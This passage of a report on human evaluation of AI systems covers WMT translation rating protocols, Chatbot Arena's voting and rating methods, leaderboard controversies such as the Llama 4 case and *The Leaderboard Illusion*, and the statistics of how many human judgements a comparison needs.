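Checking for careless raters also takes up paid time. In an attention check, organisers include a text with an obvious fault and see whether the rater marks it down. In 2025, WMT replaced these checks with control tasks, in which several raters score the same ordinary outputs and the organisers look for anyone whose scores are out of line. The scores remain useful, unlike those for a deliberately damaged text. But if the organisers treat the majority as correct, a careful rater who notices errors that the others miss will look unreliable. Removing that person would make the remaining scores less accurate, even though they would agree more closely. Attention checks avoid this problem because the organisers know where the fault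 is, but a rater can pass them by catching only obvious faults.

### Several translations on one screen

Contrastive ESA saves time without leaving anything out, because a rater reads the source once and scores several translations of it. Zouhar and colleagues tested it on 97 English segments from WMT's 2025 contest, with Japanese translations by nine systems and one professional translator. They also included two translations twice, to see whether raters would repeat their scores. Professional translators scored translations with one, two, three or four on the screen at a time, and a second set of translators repeated the exercise. No rater saw the same document in more than one of these arrangements.

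The last two columns of the table below show the average difference between two scores given to the same translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per translated segment | Errors marked per segment | Difference between two raters | Difference when one rater repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
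| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

With three translations on the screen, raters took 31% less time per translation than with one. They agreed with each other more, but not with their own earlier scores. The time saved depended on the material. For news, the time fell from 81.1 to 43.0 seconds, and for short videos from 100.3 to 71.3, presumably because raters could watch a clip once and then judge all three translations. For social media posts, three translations took as long per segment as one.

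The paper presents the 31% as a saving over standard ESA, but the team measured it against contrastive ESA showing a single translation. In a separate, smaller test, that single-translation version was slower than standard ESA (167.3 seconds against 151.0), although raters agreed better, probably because of clearer guidelines and a tutorial. Raters in this test took more than twice as long as those in the main test did with one translation, which the team attributes to the different raters and systems. An organiser who budgets from another campaign's timings could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

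Raters may not notice more when they can compare translations. With three translations on the screen instead of one, they marked fewer errors per segment and gave all ten translations higher average scores. Among the top-ranked translations, the professional one gained most, with its score rising from 75.5 to 81.3 and its rank from fifth to third. Raters may have stopped penalising legitimate choices once they saw alternatives, or they may have read each translation less closely; the experiment can't show which. Scores collected with one translation on the screen are not comparable with scores collected with three, so a system's rise from one year's contest to the next may come from the change of protocol.

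Zouhar and colleagues also looked for biases caused by the layout. A translation's position on the screen made very little difference. Placing a translation beside similar ones changed its score by between +0.4 and −1.1 points on average, depending on the arrangement. A stronger neighbour consistently lowered a translation's score, but only very slightly. Shuffling the translations spreads these effects fairly evenly across systems, as long as every system's translations appear beside the same mix of neighbours.

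### Giving the leading systems more attention

Most contests give every system the same number of human scores, although the organisers mainly want to know which of the best systems is ahead. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, propose adjusting the numbers while the campaign runs. One version works as follows:

1. Raters score a few outputs from every system.
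2. The organisers rank the systems by their average scores so far.
3. They draw the next system at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank, and a rater scores its next unscored segment.
4. They update the ranking and repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose there are 18 systems and money for 1,800 scores. If the ranking stays the same throughout, and ignoring the first step, the systems will receive roughly these numbers of scores:

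| Rank | Equal shares | Shares by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 515 |
| 2 | 100 | 258 |
| 5 | 100 | 103 |
| 10 | 100 | 52 |
| 18 | 100 | 29 |

Only the top five get more scores than they would under equal shares. The paper proves that this allocation is the best one if mistakes are weighted in a specific way toward the top of the ranking and every system's scores are equally noisy. In real data, some systems' scores are noisier than others'. Sampling by rank also keeps giving the leader the most scores when it is already far ahead. The team therefore proposes another version, which picks the system whose next score would most increase confidence in the ranking. In simulations based on WMT data, adjusting the allocation gave better rankings of the top systems for the same effort.

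A system that is unlucky in the first round will receive few further scores, so its bad start will take longer to correct. As long as every system keeps some minimum chance of selection, the ranking will eventually be right with an unlimited budget, but a real campaign may end before then.

Systems also end up with scores for different texts. Suppose system A scores 60 on a hard text and 90 on an easy one, while system B has been scored only on the hard text, with 65. A has the higher average, 75 against 65, although B did better on the only text they share. The paper corrects for this with a simple model:

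score = quality of the system + difficulty of the text + random error

The model represents a text's difficulty as a number that raises or lowers every system's score equally. A scored 30 points higher on the easy text than on the hard one, so the model predicts 95 for B on the easy text. B's average becomes 80, which puts it ahead of A. This works only if a text is equally hard for every system. If B is good at slang and bad at news, the model will overestimate its score on a news article when predicting from its score on a slang-filled post.

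### The 2026 campaign

WMT (2026) planned to use both ideas and to have people score every team's main submission, except those from obviously broken systems. It would no longer drop weak systems by automatic score or publish a preliminary automatic ranking. Raters were to see three translations at once, and WMT told participants that it would sample weaker systems "less and less". The conference programme (Machine Translate, *WMT26*, 2026) lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

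*In the Blind* counts 102,060 annotation items by 383 annotators in the organisers' release, covering 48 systems in 23 campaigns. WMT had also listed 23 language pairs, so it probably ran a human evaluation for all of them, compared with 16 pairs the year before. Whether people scored every main submission is less clear, because a list of scored systems does not show how many were left out. Restricting each team to its main submission already reduced the number of systems to score. For example, the *In the Blind* team entered seven systems, and raters scored one.

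These counts allow only a rough estimate of the annotation time. Each annotation item has 5.5 marked errors on average, but *In the Blind* reports only 1.58 per segment for its own system, which finished in the upper half of the table. An item therefore probably contains all the translations of a segment on one screen. With three translations per item, the raters gave about 306,000 scores. At the 53.7 seconds per score measured in the contrastive ESA experiment, that would take about 4,600 hours, more than twice the estimate for the 14 ESA pairs in 2025. If an item is a single translation, the total is about 1,500 hours. Neither estimate allows for differences between raters, which more than doubled the time in the contrastive ESA experiments.

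Raters scored the *In the Blind* system on 198 documents in five language pairs, including English to Japanese and English to Thai, but on only 25 in English to Simplified Chinese. Its average deficit against six strong systems was 9.5 points in Japanese, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.0 to 11.3. In Simplified Chinese the deficit was 11.3 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 16.7. The Chinese results show that the system was behind, but the wide interval leaves the size of the gap uncertain.

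The same scores also produce different rankings depending on how they are averaged. If every segment counts equally, the *In the Blind* system scores 75.8 and ranks 13th of the 44 systems in its language pairs. If scores are first averaged within each document, it scores 67.4 and ranks 20th. The main reason is that raters judged each spoken document as a single segment, while a software document could contain up to 37. Spoken documents, on which the system was weakest, made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Under the same change, machine translations that people had corrected rose from eighth place to second. Which average is right depends on whether the reader cares more about typical passages or typical documents, so more rating would not settle it.

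### Money, time, expertise and deadlines

Money is the main limit on evaluating translation between widely spoken languages. An organiser with enough money can hire more raters and finish sooner. If 100 raters had shared the 2,100 hours of work in 2025, each would have worked 21 hours, or about three days. The savings described above also lower the cost, so a campaign can cover more systems or languages on the same budget.

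Money helps less when few people can do the translating and rating. WMT's 2026 languages included Ligurian and Ladin, both spoken in parts of Italy, and the organisers thanked a Ligurian heritage council and a Ladin cultural institute among the partners that supported the translations and ratings. *In the Blind* had a similar problem with larger languages. Its team assembled machine-made references for 16 language pairs, but a single person spot-checked the results for only three pairs and briefly checked translation quality for only one.

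One response is to reserve scarce experts for the systems that are hardest to tell apart. For English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) kept only the human translation and the seven top-rated systems, and expert translators judged all eight versions of each segment side by side. That still left 3,976 translated segments to score. At the 167 seconds per segment that the slower raters needed in the contrastive ESA experiments, one pass would take about 185 hours. Those experiments also showed at most four translations on a screen, and raters already took longer per translation with four than with three. The English-to-Russian experts may have found eight manageable because the segments were shorter or the translations more alike, but results from one arrangement don't necessarily apply to the other.

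Time becomes a separate problem when a single judgement takes hours. Suppose an expert needs four hours to check a mathematical proof. The 2,100 hours that produced 106,000 translation scores would allow only 525 judgements, or about 29 proofs from each of 18 systems, each checked once. Showing several proofs side by side would save little time if each used a different argument, because the expert would have to follow every argument. Hiring more experts would let an organiser check more proofs at once, but not make any single check much faster.

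Checking can also get slower as systems improve. An expert can reject a proof at the first fatal error, but has to follow a correct one to the end. This is also true of translation, to a lesser degree, since a paragraph in the wrong language takes a moment to reject and a nearly perfect one needs a full reading. Organisers who base next year's budget on this year's checking times may therefore set aside too little.

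Deadlines cause trouble even when there is enough money and expertise, because developers have to make decisions before the human scores exist. *In the Blind* reports an example. While building its references, the team had no human scores for the new texts, so it used the 2025 scores to decide which metric to trust and chose MetricX. That metric gave TranslateGemma, an open translation model from Google, the best average of the seven model families that supplied candidates. When the human scores arrived, the translations selected from TranslateGemma averaged 54.1, compared with 79.0 for those selected from GPT-5.5. These averages cover different documents, but a comparison on matched segments also found that selections from open models did worse. They fell 14 to 17 points behind the strongest systems in the contest, while selections from GPT-5.5 or Gemini came within about two points of them.

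By the time a campaign publishes its results, developers have also moved on to newer models. WMT closed submissions on 2 July 2026 and scheduled its conference for November. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* reports scores from LLM judges on the 2026 test texts for recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Anyone who wants human scores for such models has to run another campaign or wait for the next one.

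## Public voting as human evaluation at scale

Chatbot Arena collects new human judgements every day. Its voters get free use of expensive models instead of wages, so the main costs are running the models and the website. A team based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the website in April 2023, and anyone can use it to chat with leading models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes by January 2024. The platform was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). By comparison, WMT's professional raters produced about 106,000 ESA scores in their 2025 campaign.

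### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled only as Model A and Model B. They can continue the conversation for as long as they like before choosing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a voter can't favour a model for its reputation. The site also filters out conversations that name a model or its maker.

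The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into ratings. It gives each model a single number, R, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the usual 400-point scale, which comes from chess,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B in 64% of votes, A's rating is 100 points higher. If B also beats C in 64%, A is 200 points above C and should win 76% of votes against it, even if no one has compared the two directly. This makes it possible to rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair, provided that a model's results against some opponents predict its results against others.

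Small leads take many votes to establish. A model that is 10 points ahead wins only 51.4% of votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that lead, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two equal models, an organiser needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (0.514 − 0.5)² ≈ 9,500 head-to-head votes

if the win rate is not rounded. The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and 0.25 is the variance of a nearly even vote. Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes.

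In practice, a model's rating also draws on its votes against other opponents. Chiang and colleagues tried to save votes by showing voters the pairs of models whose results were most uncertain. In a simulation, this reduced the number of votes needed to estimate the win rates between pairs from 6,800 to 4,400. The number needed to estimate the ratings, which determine the ranking, fell only from 17,200 to 16,400.

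### Voters and experts

Chiang and colleagues also checked the quality of the votes. They took a sample of contests in which GPT-4-Turbo had faced one of two weaker models and had Berkeley graduate students judge the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Voters agreed with each expert | Experts agreed with each other | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, voters | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, experts |
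|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 73% and 78% | 90% | 81% | 89% and 87% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% | 76% | 83% and 89% |

The team attributes most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. These mistakes also made the models look more alike. GPT-4-Turbo's 81% win rate against Llama-2-13b among voters corresponds to a lead of about 254 rating points, while the experts' figures imply leads of roughly 330 and 370. Voters still picked the right winner overall because GPT-4-Turbo was far ahead. The experiment is much weaker evidence that voters can correctly rank two models 10 points apart, where a small shared bias could reverse the order. GPT-4 as a judge agreed with the experts in 76% to 81% of cases, about as often as the voters did.

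### Length and formatting

One such bias concerns style. Voters tend to favour longer answers and answers with more headings, lists and bold text, much as some LLM judges favour length. Arena's correction, called style control, works like AlpacaEval's length correction but also covers formatting. It adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = (ξ_A − ξ_B) + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in formatting)

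Here P is the chance that A wins, ξ is a model's rating before conversion to the 400-point scale, and the β values describe how strongly each feature is associated with winning. The leaderboard ranks models by ξ alone. A model that wins 55% of its votes against a rival has a lead of 35 points. If the fit attributes 25 of those points to longer, more heavily formatted answers, the corrected lead is 10 points.

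The correction relies on correlations in the votes, because nobody collected votes on the same answer written at two lengths. It may therefore also remove credit for useful detail. How much style affects votes also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard in August 2025 after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

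Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, and it found two more biases in the votes from these contests. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model. This approach works only for biases that someone has thought to measure, and a flattering tone is harder to measure than the amount of bold text.

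### How few votes decide first place

A ranking based on tens of thousands of votes can depend on very few of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

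The method picks the most influential votes, and removing two random votes would hardly ever change the leader. The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, so first place meant little. Among the expert votes from MT-Bench, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355. Better raters and questions may explain the difference, or the leading models may have been further apart.

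When models are nearly tied, a few careless or dishonest voters could also decide their ranking. Chiang and colleagues tested a method of detecting such voters on 25 users they had already identified as anomalous, for example because they had typed "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users. At its stricter setting, the method caught 13 of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged one normal user. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns.

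### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Users were puzzled because the model they had access to did not seem that good. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), LMArena confirmed that the ranked model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a different version customised for human preference, and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the released version to the site and promised to update its rules.

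Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, but the ranking was no guide to the model that developers could download. The case also shows that a developer can optimise for human voters just as translation teams optimised for XCOMET, so replacing a metric with people does not remove the problem.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Researchers at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, led the team. The team collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and identified the anonymous models' developers from the models' answers about their identity. They found 27 unreleased models from Meta, tested shortly before the launch of Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. A developer could test many variants privately and publish only the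 highest-scoring one.

Selecting the best of several variants raises the published score partly through luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not really different. That is correct, but a developer who can choose between two scores benefits from such random differences. With margins of about ±21 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

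Fresh votes after the release gradually remove this advantage. Arena estimated that it would be about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would then shrink towards zero. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced larger gains, but their paper puts the increase at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena's estimate is therefore the better guide to the effect of luck.

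However, variants of a model usually differ, and new votes won't remove a real difference. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. Arena considers it a good thing that testing helps developers find their best model, but that depends on who will use the model. The version that Arena's voters like best may not be the best one for a hospital or a law firm.

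The paper also criticised unequal access to data. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the start-up Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often because users prefer that. It also disputed an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The revised paper counts open-weight and fully open-source models separately, and its two figures add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's total.

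To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts with answers judged by an LLM, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
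|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The models got much better at Arena-style prompts but no better at general knowledge. Arena rightly objects that no human voted in this experiment, so the gain on Arena's leaderboard could be smaller. But new Arena prompts resemble old ones. In the data Singh and colleagues received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

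Retiring models can also distort the rankings. The paper found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on past prompts, but the mix of prompts changes. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is good at Korean but retired early would be underrated. In a simulation with four models and a gradual shift between two tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of the others too. Arena reweights its votes to correct for showing some pairs more often than others, but this can't make up for the lack of votes on retired models' answers to newer prompts.

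### The rules since then

Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals. It now keeps a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, it has labelled a model's score "preliminary" if the votes come from anonymous testing before release, and the label stays until enough new votes arrive. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, would also rule out a repeat of the Llama 4 case. A developer who wants a score on the leaderboard before the full release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

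The policy still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them, the practice Singh and colleagues most wanted to end. They had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time. Arena says only that the number depends on its capacity. It also shares conversation data from the private tests with the developers. The rules require at least 20% of contests to be between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

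### Who pays for it

Early sponsors of the academic project included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the data science site Kaggle and Hugging Face, with further support from Google and others. The platform has since become a business. CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reports that the company raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*.

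Arena's revenue comes from selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, including firms that it also ranks. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs that use its evaluations to improve their models. By June its annualised revenue had reached $100 million. None of the criticisms above shows that a customer has bought a better rank. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of the calculations, but they can't check the private tests in the same way.

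### What the votes can separate

On 22 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. A lead of 7 points means winning about 51% of votes, and the whole top ten was within about 26 points. Another listing from late 2026, in which Arena includes the margins of error, shows how uncertain the order is:

| Place | Developer | Rating | Votes | Range of possible ranks |
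|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 9 | Google | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |

The votes show that voters prefer the top two models to the fourth, but not which of the top two is ahead. They easily separate leading models from small ones. In September 2026 Arena rated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b at 1317, which implies that voters would choose Fable 5's answer about three times in four. But Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1505, though it had joined the leaderboard four months before Fable 5 and cost half as much. If Fable 5 is the better model, its advantage hardly shows in everyday chat.

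Narrower categories have fewer votes, so their rankings are less certain. In December 2025, the top model for French in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 179 votes, which gave its score a margin of error of ±47 points and a possible rank from 1 to 38. But more votes don't help much when models are almost level. In November 2026, the software category had over 3 million votes, and Arena showed its top two models one point apart. Confirming a one-point lead would take about 950,000 votes comparing those two models directly.

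Arena has responded partly by looking for harder prompts. Its Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of prompts that Arena considers most demanding, and the company reports that this separates models more sharply. Arena has also started to use evidence other than votes. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks by signs such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. Since October, Arena, the largest system for collecting human preferences, has also relied on an LLM judge to decide which of a model's command-line operations failed.

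### Whose preferences, and about what

Arena's ratings are good evidence of what its voters prefer when they ask their own questions, but these voters are not a representative sample of the public. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and noted that chat on a website may not resemble professional use. Arena now has more than 10 million users a month, but this growth does not make the group representative.

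A model's rating depends on the mix of questions as much as on the mix of voters. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using an LLM judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. A rating that averages over such topics can change because users start asking about different ones. A company choosing a model for programming would learn little from votes on film recommendations.

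Votes are weaker evidence of whether answers are correct. The experts in 2024 needed several minutes and a search engine to judge a pair of answers, and most voters have no reason to make that effort. Many ask because they don't know the answer. If two models both give a convincing but wrong reply about a drug interaction, voters will pick the one that reads better.

Rare failures barely affect a rating, even when voters notice them. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, and voters reject that answer every time. Its win rate falls from 50% to 49.95%, which lowers its rating by about a third of a point. That is much smaller than the margin of error, which is about 5 points in each direction for a leading model with 20,000 votes.

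## Statistical theory: how many human judgements a comparison needs

Confirming a small lead on Chatbot Arena takes thousands of votes, because each vote gives little information about which model is better. Scores carry more information than votes, but they vary widely from one text to the next. An organiser can use statistical theory to estimate how many judgements a comparison needs, and how far an automatic metric can reduce that number.

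### Sample size and power

Suppose raters score two translation systems on the same n segments, and an analyst subtracts one system's score from the other's on each segment. These differences have a true average, δ, the real gap between the systems, and a standard deviation, σ. The average difference over the n segments typically differs from δ by about σ/√n, its standard error.

Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference, and the usual target is 80%. To reach that target, δ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

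δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n, so n = 7.84 × σ²/δ²

As with votes, halving the gap quadruples the number of ratings needed. The table assumes a σ of 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100 and a rating time of 90 seconds per output, which is within the range WMT recorded in 2025.

| True gap between the systems | Segments needed | Hours to score both systems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 196 | 10 |
| 2 points | 784 | 39 |
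| 1 point | 3,136 | 157 |
| 0.5 points | 12,544 | 627 |

In most of WMT's 2025 language pairs, raters scored 192 of the 384 test segments. If σ was 20 there too, that was enough to detect a gap of about 4 points. In Italian, Shy-hunyuan-MT trailed the best of the other systems by 0.7 points, and confirming a lead of that size would take 6,400 segments. A contest between 18 systems also involves 153 pairwise comparisons. If all the systems were equally good, about eight of these would still show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, and each comparison then needs about 2.5 times as many segments.

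Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) concluded in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that the most typical design for human rating studies is underpowered for the small differences that researchers often study. Automatic scores had a similar problem, since a typical translation test set of 2,000 sentences had only about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point.

An underpowered study also exaggerates the differences it finds. With 192 segments, σ = 20 and a true gap of 1 point, the test detects the gap only about 11% of the time. The measured gap has to exceed 2.8 points to count as significant, so every significant result will be at least 2.8 times the true gap in size. About 4% of the significant results will favour the wrong system. If researchers publish mainly significant results, most of the gains they report will shrink when someone repeats the study.

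### Getting more from each judgement

An organiser can also reduce σ, and the number of segments needed falls with its square. The most effective way is to have both systems translate the same texts, so that a hard text lowers both scores and its difficulty cancels out of the difference. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured this effect on six sets of WMT human scores from 2022 to 2024. Scoring the two systems on different texts would have increased the variance of the comparison by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. At the upper end, an organiser would need almost three times as many judgements for the same precision.

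Using the same rater for both systems helps for a similar reason. In the contrastive ESA experiment with one translation on the screen, scores differed by an average of 20.0 points between two raters and 9.7 points within one rater. If the errors are roughly normal, these differences have standard deviations of about 25 and 12. Considering rater noise alone, detecting a 2-point gap between systems would then take over 1,200 segments if a different person scored each system, but about 290 if the same person scored both. Real variation in the translations' quality increases both numbers.

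Rating more segments once is usually better than rating fewer segments twice. Suppose σ² is 400, half of it from real variation between segments and half from rater noise. A thousand segments with one rating per system give a variance of 400/1,000 = 0.4. If two raters instead each score the same 500 segments, averaging their scores halves only the noise, and the variance is (200 + 100)/500 = 0.6. Organisers still need some repeated ratings to measure how much the raters disagree.

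### When a biased metric beats a small human sample

A metric costs so little to run that a developer can score a very large number of texts and almost eliminate random error. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The Statistical Advantage of Automatic NLG Metrics at the System Level*, pointed out that this reduction in error can outweigh the metric's bias. They treated human scores as unbiased but noisy, and metric scores as biased but stable, and compared how often each picked the better of two systems. In machine translation, metrics did better than people when there were few human judgements or when the two systems were close in quality.

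The effect is easy to reproduce with the assumed values from the table. If the true gap is 1 point and σ is 20, the system with the higher human average really is the better one in the following share of studies:

| Segments scored by people | Studies that pick the better system |
|---|---|
| 25 | 60% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 400 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 98% |

Suppose that a metric, run on a very large test set, picks the better system for three out of four pairs with this gap. It will be right more often than a human evaluation of fewer than about 180 segments, and less often than a larger one. A developer who can collect only 50 judgements would therefore do better to use the metric, provided that its past record applies to the new systems.

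More data cannot improve the metric beyond that point. If system A is 1 point better than system B but the metric underrates A by 1.5 points relative to B, its average will approach a half-point lead for B. The metric might still score A higher by luck on 100 texts, but on a million it will score B higher almost every time, with a tiny margin of error. The three-in-four success rate describes a collection of pairs, and the developer cannot tell from the metric's scores whether this pair is one of the failures.

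Gao and colleagues found this kind of false certainty with GEMBA, an LLM judge that uses the same scale as the human scores. The 95% confidence intervals they computed from its scores were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the gap that human raters found on the full dataset. MetricX had a similar problem. For some pairs of systems, it detected the human difference less often than a small human sample did, although it had scored many times more texts.

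### Combining a metric with human scores

A biased metric can still be useful if people measure its bias and subtract it. The method comes from control variates, an older statistical technique that reduces the random error in a hard-to-obtain measurement by using a related quantity that is easier to obtain.

Suppose people score two systems on 100 segments, and system A leads by 3 points. A metric puts A ahead by 4 on the same 100 segments but by only 2 on another 10,000. The 100 segments therefore seem to have flattered A, so the analyst reduces the human estimate. The general formula is

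estimate = H + λ × (M_rest − M_scored)

where H is the average human difference, M_scored is the average metric difference on the segments that people scored, and M_rest is the average on the other segments. The number λ sets the size of the adjustment. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 3 + 0.5 × (2 − 4) = 2 points.

The metric's bias does not bias this estimate. If people scored a random sample of the segments, M_rest and M_scored have the same expected value, however wrong the metric is. A metric that always gives A an extra 10 points adds 10 to both, and the subtraction removes it. The bracket is therefore zero on average, so the whole formula has the same average as H. The metric can also use a different scale from the raters, since λ can convert one to the other.

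Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied control variates to language evaluation in *The Price of Debiasing Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Evaluation*. On summaries and answers to open-ended questions, the method lowered the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%. They proved that no unbiased method could do better with the same metric and the same human scores, so larger savings would require better metrics or less noisy judgements.

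*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to many other kinds of estimates and to predictions from any machine-learning model. The original version in effect set λ to 1, so a poor predictor could make the estimate noisier than human scores alone. A later version chooses λ from the data. For comparing two systems, the best value is

λ = Cov(h, m) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(m))

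where h and m are the human and metric score differences on a segment, L is the number of segments that people scored, and U is the number that only the metric scored. A metric unrelated to the human scores gets a λ near zero, and the analyst is left with roughly the ordinary human average.

### The squared-correlation rule

Gao and colleagues derived how much human work this saves. With the best λ, the share of the judgements that an organiser can do without is

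saving = U/(L + U) × ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the human and metric score differences across segments. If the metric scores far more segments than people do, the fraction in front is close to 1 and the saving is about ρ². The square makes moderate correlations disappointing, as the 157-hour comparison shows:

| Correlation of score differences | Judgements saved | Hours still needed |
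|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 143 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 118 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 80 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 30 |

These figures assume a large supply of extra texts. If people score half of a test set and the metric scores the rest, as the 2025 WMT numbers would allow, the fraction U/(L + U) is one half and a correlation of 0.5 saves only 12.5%. A developer who can run both systems can easily add source texts, but a contest organiser has to collect them before the submissions arrive.

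Rater noise also limits the saving, because ρ measures agreement with the scores that people gave. If half of the variance in those scores is noise, even a metric that measured the true quality of every translation perfectly would have a squared correlation of only 0.5, and would save half of the judgements. Clearer instructions or more careful raters would therefore reduce the number of judgements needed without a metric and increase the share that a metric can replace.

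### Savings on six WMT datasets

Gao and colleagues averaged the squared correlation over all pairs of systems in a dataset and called the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. The table gives the best metric for each dataset, with BLEU for comparison.

| Dataset | Best metric | Saving with the best metric | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
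| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | COMETKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | COMETKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

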